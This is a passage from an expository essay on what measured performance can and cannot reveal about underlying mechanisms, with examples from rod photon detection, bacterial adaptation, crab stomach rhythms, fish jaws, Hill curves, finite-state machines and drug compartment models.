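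The threshold is less definite than this agreement suggests. In 1946 Hugo van der Velden used the same kind of analysis and concluded that two photons were enough. His observers more often reported a flash when there had been none. The retina produces occasional false signals in the dark, so avoiding false reports requires waiting for a stronger signal. The value of θ therefore depends on the observer's caution as well as on the eye.

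This does not affect the conclusion about rods. If two photons are enough, they are even less likely to reach the same rod among hundreds. The conclusion also holds if the flash covered fewer rods than Hecht and his colleagues thought. *The discovery of the ability of rod photoreceptors* uses modern counts of rod density to estimate the number at about 240. The chance that at least two of seven photons reach the same rod is then about 8%, still far below 60%.

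Direct evidence that rods respond to single photons came in 1979, when Denis Baylor, Trevor Lamb and King-Wai Yau published recordings from single toad rods. They drew the light-sensitive end of each cell into a glass tube and measured the electric current flowing into it. When they repeated a dim flash at the same strength, the current sometimes did not change, sometimes fell by a standard amount and sometimes by about twice as much. These responses corresponded to zero, one and two photons, and their frequencies followed the Poisson distribution. Researchers later recorded single-photon responses in the rods of monkeys and mice.

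The recordings also explained the false signals. In the dark, a rod occasionally produces a response that looks exactly like its response to a photon, about once every 90 seconds in mammals according to Rieke and Baylor. Researchers had already estimated this rate from people's mistaken reports of flashes, and their estimates were within a factor of two of the rate measured in the cells.

People may sometimes be able to detect a single photon, although the evidence is weaker. In 2016 Jonathan Tinsley and colleagues used a light source that let them identify trials in which exactly one photon had been sent to the observer's eye. Observers had to say in which of two intervals the photon had arrived. They were right in 51.6% of 2,420 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The difference is only just statistically significant, although a further experiment with a different light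 source gave a similar result.

Performance in the dark showed what a rod can do, but not how a photon produces an electrical signal. Rieke and Baylor first treat the light-sensitive part of the rod as a black box, then explain how it works. A photon changes the shape of one molecule of the pigment rhodopsin, which activates at least 1,000 molecules of another protein within a second. Further reactions close several hundred of the channels through which current enters the cell. Biochemists had to study the molecules to discover these steps, because measuring how often people see a flash could not distinguish this chain of reactions from another with the same sensitivity.

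### How bacteria return to their usual behaviour

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It tumbles less when a substance that attracts it becomes more concentrated, so it swims for longer in a favourable direction. If the concentration then stays high, tumbling returns to nearly its original level, as *Non-monotonic Response to Monotonic Stimulus* describes. The bacterium can then respond to the next change.

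Biologists call this adaptation, and it is perfect when the output returns exactly to its starting level while the input stays changed. Three simple arrangements show what perfect adaptation can reveal about a mechanism.

Proportional feedback reduces a system's output in proportion to its current level. If the input changes by *u* and the feedback has strength *c*, the output settles with a change of *u* / (1 + *c*). With *c* = 9, one-tenth of the disturbance remains. Stronger feedback reduces the remaining error but never removes it.

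The input could also affect the output along two matched paths. One quickly raises the output by *au*, and the other slowly lowers it by *bu*. The final change is (*a* − *b*)*u*, which is zero only if *a* and *b* are equal. If the cell makes slightly too little of one protein and *b* falls by 10%, a tenth of the initial rise remains permanently.

Integral feedback uses a quantity *z* that accumulates the error. If *y* is the output and *y*₀ its usual level, then:

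d*z*/d*t* = *k*(*y* − *y*₀)

As long as *y* differs from *y*₀, *z* keeps changing and pushes the output back. The system can come to rest only when d*z*/d*t* = 0. Since *k* is not zero, *y* must then equal *y*₀, whatever the input is. In the simplest case, where *y* = *u* − *z*, a sudden change in the input produces an error that shrinks in proportion to e^(−*kt*). *k* determines how quickly the output returns, but not where it ends up. This result assumes that the system settles, which some feedback systems fail to do.

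The three arrangements differ most clearly when the protein amounts change. Matched paths should no longer cancel, while integral feedback should still bring the output back exactly.

In 1997 Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed a model of the *E. coli* system with this property. Its receptors, the proteins that detect attractants, carry small chemical tags called methyl groups, which make them more active. Active receptors cause tumbling. In the model, one enzyme adds methyl groups at a constant rate *r*, and another removes them only from active receptors. If *z* is the number of methyl groups and *y* the receptor activity, then:

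d*z*/d*t* = *r* − *by* = −*b*(*y* − *r*/*b*)

This is integral feedback with *y*₀ = *r*/*b*. *k* is negative because methyl groups raise activity. When an attractant reduces receptor activity, the second enzyme removes fewer methyl groups, so they build up until activity returns to *r*/*b*.

In the model, a cell with more of the enzyme that adds methyl groups has a higher *r*, and so a higher usual level of activity. It should therefore tumble more often than normal in steady conditions, yet still return to its own new level after a change. Uri Alon and colleagues tested this less obvious prediction in 1999 by altering the amounts of several proteins in living bacteria, sometimes many-fold. The usual tumbling rate and the adaptation time both changed considerably, but the cells still returned precisely to their own usual rate.

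Tau-Mu Yi and colleagues pointed out in 2000 that the Barkai–Leibler model contains integral feedback. They also argued that a system must contain it to keep adapting perfectly when its parameters change. In *Universal structures for adaptation in biochemical reaction networks*, Araujo and Liotta (2023) extended this kind of result to chemical reaction networks of any size. They showed that every network capable of adaptation uses a form of integral control, which may combine several separate integrals.

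These proofs apply to exact adaptation, but real measurements are never exact. A slowly leaking accumulator and very strong proportional feedback would both leave a small error, and measuring a return to within 3% is not enough to tell these apart. A constant output after a small change in input is also poor evidence of exact adaptation. Jin and Rempala (2026), in *Infinitesimal homeostasis in mass-action systems*, study systems whose output has zero slope at a particular input. For example, if the output rises by the square of the change in input, a change of 0.1 raises it by only 0.01, but a change of 1 raises it by 1. The output would seem constant to someone who tested only small changes. The bacterial case is convincing because the return stayed precise in cells with very different amounts of protein.

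Barkai and Leibler relied less purely on performance than the work on viruses and vision did, because they already knew which enzymes add and remove methyl groups. The bacteria's performance helped them work out how these known parts had to be organised.

### How many circuits can adapt

In 2009, Wenzhe Ma and colleagues asked which circuits of three proteins could adapt. *Discovering adaptation-capable biological network structures using control-theoretic approaches* describes their search. Each protein can act on itself and on the other two, which makes nine possible links. Each link can activate, inhibit or be absent, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 possible circuits. According to *A Characterization of Scale Invariant Responses in Enzymatic Networks*, 3,645 of these have no route from the input to the output, leaving 16,038.

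Ma and colleagues simulated circuits with 10,000 parameter sets each, over 160 million simulations in total. They required the output to respond strongly at first and then return close to its starting level. The initial response had to be proportionally larger than the change in input, and the final error had to be less than a tenth of that change. If the input rose by 20%, for instance, the output had to change by more than 20% and then settle within 2% of its starting level.

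Only 395 circuits, about 2% of those possible, met these requirements robustly. Each belonged to at least one of two families. In one family, the output affects a third protein, which acts as a buffer and pushes the output back, as in the feedback described above. In the other, which engineers call an incoherent feedforward loop, the input affects the output along two paths with opposite effects.

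The feedforward family can avoid the weakness of the matched paths if its paths combine in the right way. Suppose a protein *B* slowly rises to match the input *u*, and the output is *su*/*B*, where *s* is a constant. If *u* suddenly doubles, so does the output. As *B* catches up, the output falls back to *s*. It returns to exactly the same level for any input, as long as *B* ends up proportional to the input.

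An experimenter who only changed the input could not tell this circuit from one with feedback. One way to distinguish them is to disturb the output directly, for example by halving *s*. In the feedforward circuit, the output would stay at half its previous level because nothing monitors it. With integral feedback, it would return to *y*₀.

The search therefore narrowed the mechanism to two families but left hundreds of possible circuits. It covered only circuits of up to three proteins that follow standard enzyme equations. *E. coli* uses more proteins, so the list could not be expected to include its actual circuit, although the feedback family does describe how that circuit works. A later section on identifiability discusses whether perfect measurements of input and output could single out one circuit.

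### When such an inference is sound

Each of these cases had few rival mechanisms, and the investigators had reason to think they had included the important ones. A heritable change that makes bacteria resistant must happen either before they meet the virus or as a result of meeting it. A rod must need either one photon or more than one to respond. The possibilities are less obvious for perfect adaptation, where the mathematical proofs matter because they rule out whole classes of circuit, including ones no one has thought of. Most questions about mechanisms have more possible answers than these did, partly because these were narrow. Luria and Delbrück asked when resistance arose, and would have had far more possibilities to consider if they had asked which molecule had changed.

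Rival explanations must also predict different values for something that can be measured. More precise daytime averages would not have distinguished the basking lizard from the mammal. Both explanations of bacterial resistance predicted that resistant bacteria would exist, so finding them could not settle which was right. The spread of the counts distinguished the explanations, though Luria had at first regarded it as a nuisance. The explanations also made different predictions about whether the proportion of resistant cells would rise over time, but this was too difficult to measure before the chemostat.

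Exact predictions let researchers calculate how strongly the evidence favours one mechanism over another, by comparing how probable the results are under each. Eleven empty samples out of 20 are extremely improbable if resistance arises on contact and every culture is alike, but unremarkable if it arises by occasional mutation. The comparison covers only mechanisms that someone has specified. It cannot rule out others that would have produced the same results, as unequal conditions between cultures might have.

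An independent check is most useful when it does not share the assumptions of the original inference. The Lederbergs' replica plating did not require any theory of how the number of survivors varies between cultures. Baylor and his colleagues recorded directly from rod cells, so their results did not depend on how carefully an observer reported seeing a flash. Repeating the 1942 experiment with more people would have given a more precise curve, but it would not have corrected any mistake in inferring from that curve how rods respond to light.

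## Different mechanisms that produce the same performance

Luria and Delbrück had only two explanations of resistance to choose between. A researcher studying how a crab's nervous system produces the rhythm of its stomach has far more, because model circuits with very different settings produce almost the same rhythm. Fish jaws and chemical reactions in cells present the same difficulty. Measuring such a performance more precisely may still not reveal which mechanism produces it.

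### Degeneracy, redundancy and multiple realisability

In *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*, Edelman and Gally (2001) argue that degeneracy occurs at every level of biology, from genes to populations. A system is degenerate when structurally different parts produce the same output. The genetic code is one example. Cells build proteins by reading genetic material three letters at a time, and six different three-letter sequences specify the amino acid leucine. Unrelated enzymes that catalyse the same reaction, and so share an EC number, are another example.

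Redundancy means having identical spare parts. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* compares a boat that has both sails and oars, which is degenerate, with a boat that has two engines, which is redundant. Either boat can keep moving if one means of propulsion breaks, but bad fuel would stop both engines, while a calm would disable only the sails. *Networked buffering* draws the distinction partly on this basis, since degenerate parts respond alike under only some conditions. An investigator may therefore be able to tell degenerate parts apart by changing the conditions, which would not work with identical spares.

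Philosophers have a related idea, multiple realisability, which holds that one kind of state can occur in different materials. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that a human and an octopus could both be in pain although their nervous systems are very different, so pain could not be identical with one particular kind of brain state. Putnam's claim is about what pain is, whereas biologists can check for degeneracy by measuring parts. Degeneracy also occurs where the materials are the same. For example, two crabs with the same types of ion channel in different amounts show degeneracy, but a philosopher could reasonably say that both realise the stomach rhythm in the same way.

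### The rhythm of a crab's stomach

In crabs and lobsters, the pyloric rhythm drives muscles in the rear part of the stomach. A small cluster of nerve cells, the stomatogastric ganglion, produces this rhythm even after researchers remove the ganglion from the animal. The circuit has 13 neurons in crabs, according to *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* (Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues, 2022).

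Each cycle starts with a burst of electrical pulses from the pacemaker, which consists of one neuron called AB and two called PD. The burst inhibits the other neurons, a single LP neuron and several PY neurons, which fire on the rebound when it ends. LP fires first because it receives mostly a fast type of inhibition that soon wears off, while the PY neurons receive more of a slow type. The PY neurons then fire and inhibit LP, and the next pacemaker burst silences them all. The neurons therefore normally fire in the order PD, LP, PY.

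How a neuron fires depends on its ion channels, pores in the cell membrane that let charged particles through. The conductance of a type of channel measures how easily current flows through it, so a cell with more open channels of that type has a higher conductance. Synapses, the connections between neurons, also have conductances, which determine their strength.

Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) wanted to know how precisely an animal has to set all these conductances. Their model circuit had three neurons, one each for the pacemaker, LP and PY, and seven synapses. They used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with its own set of channel conductances. Four of the synapses could have any of five strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance), and the three synapses onto PY could have any of six. The number of possible circuits was:

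5 × 5 × 6 × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

Prinz and colleagues simulated all of them. About 4 million, or 20%, produced bursts in the right order. To count as realistic, a circuit also had to fall within two standard deviations of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 measures, such as the length of the cycle (1.5 seconds on average) and of each burst. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total.

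The realistic circuits included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, including zero. In one pair of circuits with almost identical output, all the conductances that Prinz and colleagues compared differed at least threefold. The researchers also picked out three groups of circuits, the largest with 633 members, in which every circuit was within 10% of a chosen reference circuit on all 15 measures. Even within these groups, most synapses still varied over the full range.

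Someone who knew only the rhythm could infer that the seventh synapse, from LP to PY, was weak, and could narrow down which version of the pacemaker the circuit had. They could say much less about the other connections. The LP to PY synapse was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the realistic circuits, and it is also weak in real animals. Fast, medium and slow rhythms came from different versions of the pacemaker.

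The 2.2% success rate would presumably have been lower for circuits of arbitrary neurons, because Prinz and colleagues chose neurons that already behaved properly in isolation. The pacemakers burst on their own, and the LP and PY neurons fired on rebound from inhibition. The wide spread of working settings is not unique to this model. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes circuits that produce similar rhythms with much simpler model neurons, in which seven of the 15 parameters still spanned more than 94% of their allowed range.

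Each conductance can vary widely across working circuits, but only some combinations produce the rhythm. In *Training deep neural density estimators to identify mechanistic models of neural dynamics*, Gonçalves, Lueckmann and colleagues (2020) fitted a version of the model to a recording from a crab, allowing all 31 conductances to vary. They trained an artificial neural network on simulations to estimate which settings would reproduce the recording. When they chose each conductance separately from the range found in working circuits, the new circuit rarely produced the rhythm. When they fixed 29 conductances at values from a working circuit, the other two had to lie within narrow limits, and a change in one often required a matching change in the other.

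Gonçalves and colleagues also found a path between two very different settings along which the rhythm stayed almost the same, but leaving the path soon destroyed it. Real neurons show some of the same compensation. When researchers made PD and LP neurons produce more of one potassium current, another current increased and offset it.

### Circuits that look alike and fail differently

Real animals also vary. Prinz and colleagues cite recordings in which a conductance in the same identifiable neuron differed severalfold between animals. The rhythm varies less. Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues measured it in 346 crabs under normal conditions and found that features such as cycle length had a standard deviation of about a tenth of the mean. They note that in lobsters the cycle can be two to three times as long in one animal as in another, but the relative timing of the bursts is much more constant.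 So when researchers say these circuits perform alike, they mainly mean that the order and relative timing of the bursts are similar.

Measuring every component of one animal's circuit is difficult, so the evidence that whole circuits differ comes mostly from models. Disturbing real circuits provides further evidence. *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (Onasch and Gjorgjieva, 2020) describes earlier experiments on crustaceans in which circuits that normally produce the same rhythm "crash" in different ways at extreme temperatures.

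Gorur-Shandilya and colleagues catalogued the ways the crab's rhythm can fail. They divided recordings from 426 crabs into 94,844 segments of 20 seconds. Some were recorded under normal conditions, and others during experiments that changed the temperature or acidity, or cut the nerve carrying chemical signals to the ganglion. A computer program placed similar segments close together on a map, and the researchers then inspected and labelled each region. The rhythm was regular in 57% of the segments. In others, LP skipped cycles, or LP fell silent while PD kept bursting, or both neurons fired irregularly.

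Different failures do not prove that the animals had different conductances, because the crabs may have been in different condition or researchers may have damaged some ganglia more than others while removing them. But simulations show that differences in conductance could be enough to cause different failures. Onasch and Gjorgjieva studied 7,690 model circuits, each with two neurons that inhibit each other and so take turns to fire. In every circuit the second neuron started firing half a cycle after the first, to within 3% of the cycle. When Onasch and Gjorgjieva raised or lowered individual conductances in steps, circuits that had looked alike could differ greatly in how far this timing shifted. Knowing only a few of a circuit's conductances was sometimes enough to predict its response. Perturbing a circuit can therefore reveal some information about its mechanism that its normal rhythm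 does not.

Recent simulations suggest that the pyloric rhythm tolerates changes in its synapses better than changes inside its neurons. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, generated 100 models with similar rhythms and widely varying conductances. Each had 27 conductances inside its neurons and seven in its synapses. They randomly changed all the conductances in one group or the other, by up to 100% in either direction, and checked whether the rhythm survived. They ran 1,000 trials per model at each size of change. All 100 models tolerated changes in their synapses better, though some were much more robust than others.

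Changing 27 conductances at once gives the rhythm more ways to fail than changing seven, so this result does not show that a single synapse matters less than a single type of channel. Fournier and colleagues also varied conductances two at a time in two of the models. The rhythm survived in 49–61% of the tested range for pairs inside neurons and 62–94% for pairs of synapses. This comparison is fairer, but the pairs inside neurons were the sodium and potassium conductances that produce the electrical pulses, and these conductances may be unusually sensitive. The synapses were also all inhibitory, and Fournier and colleagues accept that a circuit with mostly excitatory synapses might give a different result.

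### Fish jaws with the same output

Degeneracy is easier to see in a mechanism with a few rigid parts. Labrids, the family of fishes that includes the wrasses, have a four-bar linkage in their jaws, in which four stiff pieces form a loop with a hinge at each corner. When the lower jaw rotates, the linkage rotates a bone in the upper jaw called the maxilla. Wainwright, Alfaro and colleagues (2005), in *Many-to-One Mapping of Form to Function*, describe the linkage's performance by a ratio called Maxillary KT:

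Maxillary KT = rotation of the maxilla / rotation of the lower jaw

If the ratio is 0.8, a 30° rotation of the lower jaw turns the maxilla by 24°.

Lengthening all four bars by the same factor does not change any of the angles, so for a given starting position and rotation of the lower jaw, the output depends on three ratios between the bar lengths. Fixing Maxillary KT imposes one condition on these ratios, which generally leaves two free to vary. Several labrid species have a Maxillary KT of 0.8 but differ in Nasal KT, a second mechanical property of the linkage. A biologist who measured both would know more about the shape of the jaw, but could not determine it completely from these measurements.

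Wainwright and colleagues also simulated the evolution of these linkages on family trees of 500 species. The diversity of jaw shapes accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the diversity of Maxillary KT. In another simulation, they selected for the same mechanical output, starting from three different shapes. The jaws became similar in shape only when their starting shapes were similar. The shape of a jaw therefore depends on the fish's ancestry and on what the jaw has to do.

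Extreme performances generally reveal more about structure than moderate ones. In *Ubiquity of many-to-one mapping in functional traits*, Alfaro, Collar and Wainwright combined data from several comparative studies with simulations and found that far fewer structures can generally produce an extreme value of a functional trait than a moderate value. Their example is maximum bite force, which in a simple model is proportional to the cross-section of the jaw muscles multiplied by the leverage of the lower jaw.

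Suppose, for illustration, that muscle area can be any whole number from 1 to 10 and leverage any multiple of 0.1 up to 1. Four combinations give a product of 2.4 (3 × 0.8, 4 × 0.6, 6 × 0.4 and 8 × 0.3), but only the largest muscle with the greatest leverage gives the maximum of 10. A biologist could therefore infer the structure of a fish if it had the strongest possible bite, but not if its bite were moderate. The inference depends on the model being complete, and would fail if some fish had muscle that pulled harder for its size.

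### One curve from many reactions

Biochemists often find that a response rises slowly at first, then steeply, and finally levels off. They commonly describe such S-shaped curves with the Hill equation, which Archibald Hill proposed in 1910 for the binding of oxygen to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood:

*y* = *x*^*n* / (*K*^*n* + *x*^*n*)

Here *x* is the input, such as the concentration of a signal, and *y* is the response as a fraction of its maximum. *K* is the input that produces half the maximum response. The Hill coefficient, *n*, sets how steeply the response rises with the input. If *x* is twice *K* and *n* is 2, then *y* = 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.8.

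| *n* | Response at half of *K* | Response at twice *K* | Increase in input that raises the response from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 67% | 81 times |
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 9 times |
| 2.8 | 13% | 87% | 4.8 times |
| 4 | 6% | 94% | 3 times |

Haemoglobin has four binding sites for oxygen but a Hill coefficient (*n*) of about 2.8, so *n* does not necessarily equal the number of molecules that bind. Oxygen molecules bind to haemoglobin one after another, and each makes it easier for the next to bind. A coefficient of 4 would require all four sites to fill at once, with no partly filled molecules.

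A protein with two identical sites shows how partly filled molecules lower the coefficient. When half of all the sites are occupied, there are as many full molecules as empty ones. Let there be *w* half-filled molecules for every empty one. The Hill coefficient at this point works out as:

*n* = 4 / (2 + *w*)

If there are no half-filled molecules, *n* is 2. If the sites fill independently, *w* is 2 and *n* is 1. With *w* = 0.5, *n* is 1.6, although the protein still has two sites.

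Nor does a steep curve show that several molecules bind to one protein. Frank (2013), in *Input-output relations in biological systems*, describes several processes that can produce a Hill coefficient above 1. The simplest does involve joint binding. If two signal molecules must bind together to activate a target, the rate of activation is proportional to *S*², where *S* is the signal concentration. Let *N* be the total number of target molecules, *A* the number that are active, *g* the activation constant and δ the rate at which active molecules switch off. At equilibrium, activation and inactivation balance:

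*gS*²(*N* − *A*) = δ*A*, so *A*/*N* = *S*² / (δ/*g* + *S*²)

This is the Hill equation with *n* = 2 and *K*² = δ/*g*.

Other processes give a similar curve without joint binding. A cell may contain a substance that binds and inactivates the signal. This substance captures most of a weak signal, so the effect is small, but a stronger signal uses up the supply and the response rises. Alternatively, one enzyme may activate the target while another inactivates it. If both enzymes are working near their maximum rate, a small increase in the signal can greatly change the proportion of the target that is active.

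A steep response can also build up over a series of reactions, each of which weakens a faint signal a little more. Frank simulated a chain of 12 reactions, each with a Hill coefficient between 1 and 2. When the coefficients averaged 1.75, the Hill equation that best fitted the whole chain had a coefficient of 2.8. Haemoglobin has about the same coefficient, but it is a single protein with four interacting sites.

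Frank argues that the most common patterns in nature are those that the largest number of different processes can produce. When many steps combine, the details of each tend to disappear, leaving a few typical curves. If he is right, the fact that the Hill equation fits so many systems is a reason not to infer a particular mechanism from a good fit.

This is convincing as a warning, but less so as an explanation of why the curve is common. How common a pattern is depends on how often each process occurs in cells as well as on how many processes could produce it, so one very common process could outweigh many rare ones. The curves also agree only approximately. Frank notes that the curves produced by an inactivating substance do not match the Hill equation exactly, and that his chains of reactions responded less to weak signals than the fitted equation would predict. Precise measurements at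 low concentrations might therefore rule out some of the mechanisms. In other cases, no measurement of inputs and outputs could do so, as the next section explains.

### When the differences matter

Differences in mechanism that are hidden by identical performance matter most when someone intervenes in the mechanism. Bernard (2023), in *Brain's Best Kept Secret*, imagines several animals with the same rhythm receiving a drug that blocks one type of potassium channel. If their circuits rely on this channel to different degrees, the drug could disrupt the rhythm in some animals and have little effect in others, so the average effect might not describe any of them well.

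The models of Prinz and colleagues illustrate this, but only for part of the circuit. Two of their five LP neurons lack the channel, so a drug that acted on LP alone would have no direct effect in circuits with either of those two. All five pacemakers have the channel, so a drug that reached the whole circuit would act on the pacemaker in every case.

Averaging can also produce a mechanism that no animal has. In the simple model of bite force, the product of muscle area and leverage is 1.2 for a fish with an area of 2 and leverage of 0.6, and also for a fish with an area of 6 and leverage of 0.2. Their average area is 4 and their average leverage is 0.4, so the product of the averages is 1.6. A model built from these averages would predict a bite force a third higher than that of either fish.

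Differences between healthy animals and those that have been injured or ill are hard to interpret. Bernard gives the hypothetical case of people with epilepsy whose vision is normal. The cells involved in their vision might differ from those of other people, and a researcher who compared the two groups' averages might suspect that these differences contributed to the epilepsy. But they could be adjustments that have preserved normal vision. Researchers would need to reverse the differences, or follow them over time, to find out whether they cause harm, compensate for it or do neither.

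New conditions can expose differences too, as high temperatures do in crabs. A single test may not cover even the normal range of conditions. Prinz and colleagues point out that the pyloric circuit produces different rhythms when different signalling chemicals reach it. Some of their 452,516 realistic circuits might fail to produce these other rhythms, so requiring all of them might leave fewer candidates.

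For other purposes, researchers can ignore the differences. Someone who wants to know how far a labrid's upper jaw will turn needs only the Maxillary KT and the rotation of the lower jaw. Pharmacologists often use the Hill equation to describe how a drug's effect depends on its dose without making any claim about mechanism, and researchers who model large biochemical circuits use it the same way for individual components. Like the line fitted to the lizards' temperatures, these descriptions are reliable only in conditions similar to the original measurement conditions.

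## What inputs and outputs alone can determine

Evidence about performance can fit more than one mechanism for two reasons. The investigator may have too few data, in which case more tests of the same kind would show which mechanism is right. Or the mechanisms may give the same outputs in every test that anyone could run from outside the system, in which case more tests of that kind would not help. Experiments alone cannot distinguish these cases, because the answer depends on outputs that nobody has observed yet, so the investigator also needs mathematics.

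### Two lamps that always agree

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a finite-state machine from its inputs and outputs. Such a machine is always in one of a limited number of internal states. Its current state determines its output and, together with the input, its next state.

Imagine two lamps, each with a single button. The first has two states, A (off) and B (on), and each press switches it between them. The second has four states, and each press moves it to the next, with state 4 leading back to state 1. Its light is off in states 1 and 3 and on in states 2 and 4.

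| Presses so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Light on either lamp** | off | on | off | on | off |
| **State of the two-state lamp** | A | B | A | B | A |
| **State of the four-state lamp** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

An observer cannot tell these lamps apart, however many times they are pressed. We can prove this by matching state A with states 1 and 3, and state B with states 2 and 4. Matching states show the same light, and pressing both lamps always takes them from one pair of matching states to another. Lamps that start in matching states will therefore show the same light after any number of presses.

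A lamp with 1,000 states could alternate correctly for 999 presses and then stay on at the next. Someone who stopped after 999 presses would take it for an ordinary lamp. Moore proved that for any experiment on a machine, a different machine would have given the same results, and a longer experiment would tell the two apart.

Knowing the maximum number of states the machine can have removes this risk. Suppose a lamp has at most 1,000 states and alternates correctly for 1,000 presses. Counting the starting state, it has gone through a sequence of 1,001 states, so at least one state must have occurred twice. From then on, the lamp can only repeat a loop the tester has already seen. The tester therefore knows how the lamp will always behave, but not whether it has two states, four or several hundred.

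The outputs set a lower limit on the number of states a machine has. A lamp that alternates, for example, needs at least two. Moore showed that among machines that behave alike and can get from any of their states to any other, the smallest design is unique, apart from the names of the states. Behaviour therefore determines the simplest machine that could produce it, but the real one may be far larger. One example, discussed in a later section, is a machine that looks up every answer in a stored table.

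### Where a drug leaves the body

Most models in physiology describe quantities that change continuously, such as the amount of a drug in the blood. They contain unknown constants, called parameters, which researchers estimate from measurements. A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect measurements of the model's inputs and outputs, with no noise and no limit on duration, would determine its value. Some definitions, including the one in *Identifiability results for several classes of linear compartment models* (2014), also count a parameter as identifiable if such measurements would narrow it to a finite number of values.

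Villaverde, Tsiantis and Banga (2019), in *Full observability and estimation of unknown inputs, states and parameters*, distinguish structural identifiability from practical identifiability, which is how precisely the available data determine a parameter. A parameter that is not structurally identifiable cannot be practically identifiable, however good the data. They advise researchers to check a model's structure before fitting it, to avoid mistaking a flaw in the model for a shortage of data.

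Pharmacologists often divide the body into one or two compartments. Suppose that compartment 1 is the blood and compartment 2 is the other tissues. A drug enters the blood at rate *u*, moves into the tissues at rate *k*₂₁ and returns at rate *k*₁₂. It also leaves the body from the blood at rate *k*₀₁ and from the tissues at rate *k*₀₂. Each *k* is the fraction that moves per hour. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts in the two compartments, then:

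d*x*₁/d*t* = *u* − (*k*₂₁ + *k*₀₁)*x*₁ + *k*₁₂*x*₂

d*x*₂/d*t* = *k*₂₁*x*₁ − (*k*₁₂ + *k*₀₂)*x*₂

A researcher who samples only the blood sees *x*₁ but not *x*₂, so the next step is to eliminate *x*₂. Rearranging the first equation gives *k*₁₂*x*₂ in terms of *x*₁ and *u*. Differentiating the first equation and substituting for *x*₂ then gives:

d²*x*₁/d*t*² + (*a* + *b*) d*x*₁/d*t* + (*ab* − *c*)*x*₁ = d*u*/d*t* + *bu*

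where *a* = *k*₂₁ + *k*₀₁, *b* = *k*₁₂ + *k*₀₂ and *c* = *k*₁₂*k*₂₁.

This is an input-output equation, which *Linear compartmental models* (2018) defines as one that holds for every solution of the model and contains only its parameters, inputs, outputs and their derivatives. Blood samples can provide information about the parameters only through the equation's coefficients. These give *b*, then *a*, and then *c*, so there are three quantities for four unknowns.

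Here *a* is the total rate at which the drug leaves the blood, *b* is the total rate at which it leaves the tissues, and *c* is the product of the two rates in the loop from blood to tissues and back. *Identifiable paths and cycles in linear compartmental models* (2020) describes larger models in which researchers can also recover the products of rates around loops, but not each rate separately.

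Suppose the samples give *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *c* = 6. After a single unit dose, the amount in the blood is then the sum of two terms that decay at rates *r*, where *r*² − 7*r* + 6 = 0, so *r* is 1 or 6. The amount starts at 1 and initially falls at a rate of 3, which requires weights of 0.6 and 0.4:

*x*₁ = 0.6e^(−*t*) + 0.4e^(−6*t*)

Each of these sets of parameters produces exactly this curve:

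| *k*₂₁ | *k*₁₂ | *k*₀₁ | *k*₀₂ | Share of dose that leaves from the blood | Peak amount in the tissues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 100% | 0.17 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 0.23 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% | 0.35 |

Any value of *k*₂₁ between 1.5 and 3 fits the blood samples equally well if the other rates are adjusted to match. Outside that range, one of the rates of loss would have to be negative. Blood samples therefore limit each rate to a range but don't determine its value, and they don't show where the drug leaves the body. Giving the dose slowly or in several parts would not help, because the input-output equation is the same for any input *u*.

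The difference could matter to a patient. If the tissues included the liver and it stopped breaking the drug down, *k*₀₂ would fall to zero. With the rates in the middle row, the drug would still leave the body from the blood. With those in the bottom row, it would never leave the body, and 40% of each dose would stay in the blood permanently. Villaverde and his colleagues warn that errors of this kind can lead to wrong diagnoses and poor treatment.

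Sampling the tissues separates the candidates. After a unit dose, the amount there is:

*x*₂ = (*k*₂₁/5)(e^(−*t*) − e^(−6*t*))

The amount in the tissue compartment is 0.4(e^(−*t*) − e^(−6*t*)) for the middle row and 0.6(e^(−*t*) − e^(−6*t*)) for the bottom row, which is 50% larger at every moment. The amount initially rises at the rate *k*₂₁, and the other three rates then follow from *a*, *b* and *c*. But the researcher must measure the amount, not just the concentration. The two curves have the same shape, so a researcher who didn't know the compartment's volume couldn't distinguish a 50% larger amount from a volume one-third smaller.

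The researcher could instead assume that no drug leaves the body directly from the tissues. Setting *k*₀₂ to zero leaves three unknowns, which the three quantities are enough to determine. Modellers often remove a route of loss in this way to make a model identifiable. But if the true rates were those in the bottom row, the researcher would arrive at the top row, where all four values are wrong even though the fit is perfect.

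Too little data can cause a similar-looking problem. An hour after the dose, the fast term accounts for less than half a percent of the drug in the blood, so someone who took the first sample then would see little but the slow decay and could not work out even *a*, *b* and *c*. Earlier samples would solve that problem, but no blood sample could show whether *k*₀₁ is zero.

### Pictures or descriptions in the mind

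Psychologists met the same difficulty in the 1970s, when they disagreed about how the mind stores what people visualise. Some held that a mental image represents a scene as an arrangement in space, much as a picture does. Others held that the mind stores propositions, which are abstract statements that can be true or false, such as "the knight is next to the king".

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not settle the dispute over mental imagery. A theory of how the mind stores information makes predictions only when combined with an account of how the mind uses that information, so an experiment tests a representation and a set of processes together. Theorists can therefore change the representation and still predict the same behaviour by changing the processes to compensate.

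He made this precise by dividing a theory into three operations. *E* encodes a stimulus *S* as a picture, *T* transforms the picture, and *D* turns the result into a response, so the response is *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*))). Now let *f* translate pictures into descriptions without losing any distinction, and let *f*⁻¹ translate them back. A rival theory can store only descriptions if it uses these operations:

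- encoding: apply *E*, then *f*
- transformation: apply *f*⁻¹, then *T*, then *f*
- response: apply *f*⁻¹, then *D*

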